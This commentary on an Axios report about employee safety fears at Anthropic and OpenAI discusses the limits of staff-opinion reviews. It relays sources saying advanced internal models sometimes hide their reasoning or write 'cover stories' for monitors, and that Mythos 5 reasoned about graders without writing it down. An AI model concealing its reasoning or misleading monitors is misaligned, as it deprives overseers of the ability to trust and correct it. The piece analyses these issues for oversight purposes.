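A company's published reports may not include the opinions of its staff. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, Axios, 24 November 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with the debates inside the two companies. According to these sources, many employees no longer believe the most powerful internal models can be released safely. Some think the problems can be fixed, while others want the companies to stop training new models. Several employees felt executives did not understand how severe the risks were, and some feared executives would put profits ahead of safety.

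Two dozen sources are enough to show that more than one or two people share the concern, but not how common it is, because worried employees have more reason to talk to a journalist. The article also gives no figures for how the unreleased models performed, so readers can't check whether the concern is justified.

Sources told Mills that the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning entirely, or write a "cover story" to satisfy the people monitoring them. In May, Anthropic had rated the match between Opus 4.8's reasoning and its later behaviour as very high. Both accounts could be right, since they concern different models. In June, however, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 almost never wrote down its reasoning about graders, although measurements inside the network showed that this reasoning occurred. If the newest models do write cover stories, reviewers should give those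 models' reasoning text less weight than the published results for older models suggest.

The article also shows a limitation of the reviews by Claude models. Mythos Preview searched Slack for concerns missing from the report, but an employee who will share a worry only anonymously with a journalist may never write it where the employer and its models can read it. A review could therefore find that a report accurately reflects the internal discussion even though many staff privately disagree with the report. A confidential survey, or interviews by an outside reviewer, might uncover those opinions.

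In their replies to Mills, an OpenAI spokesperson said the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases, and an Anthropic spokesperson pointed out that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe. The Anthropic spokesperson also said the company had delayed the start of a recent model's training to improve security. The incidents with early versions of Mythos Preview support the point about internal use, since many happened while only Anthropic's staff and a few pilot users had access.

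According to Mills, people at both companies are debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. If they do, the most important decision will be whether to let staff use the model. Anthropic made that decision for Mythos Preview after 24 hours of testing and explained it publicly six weeks later.
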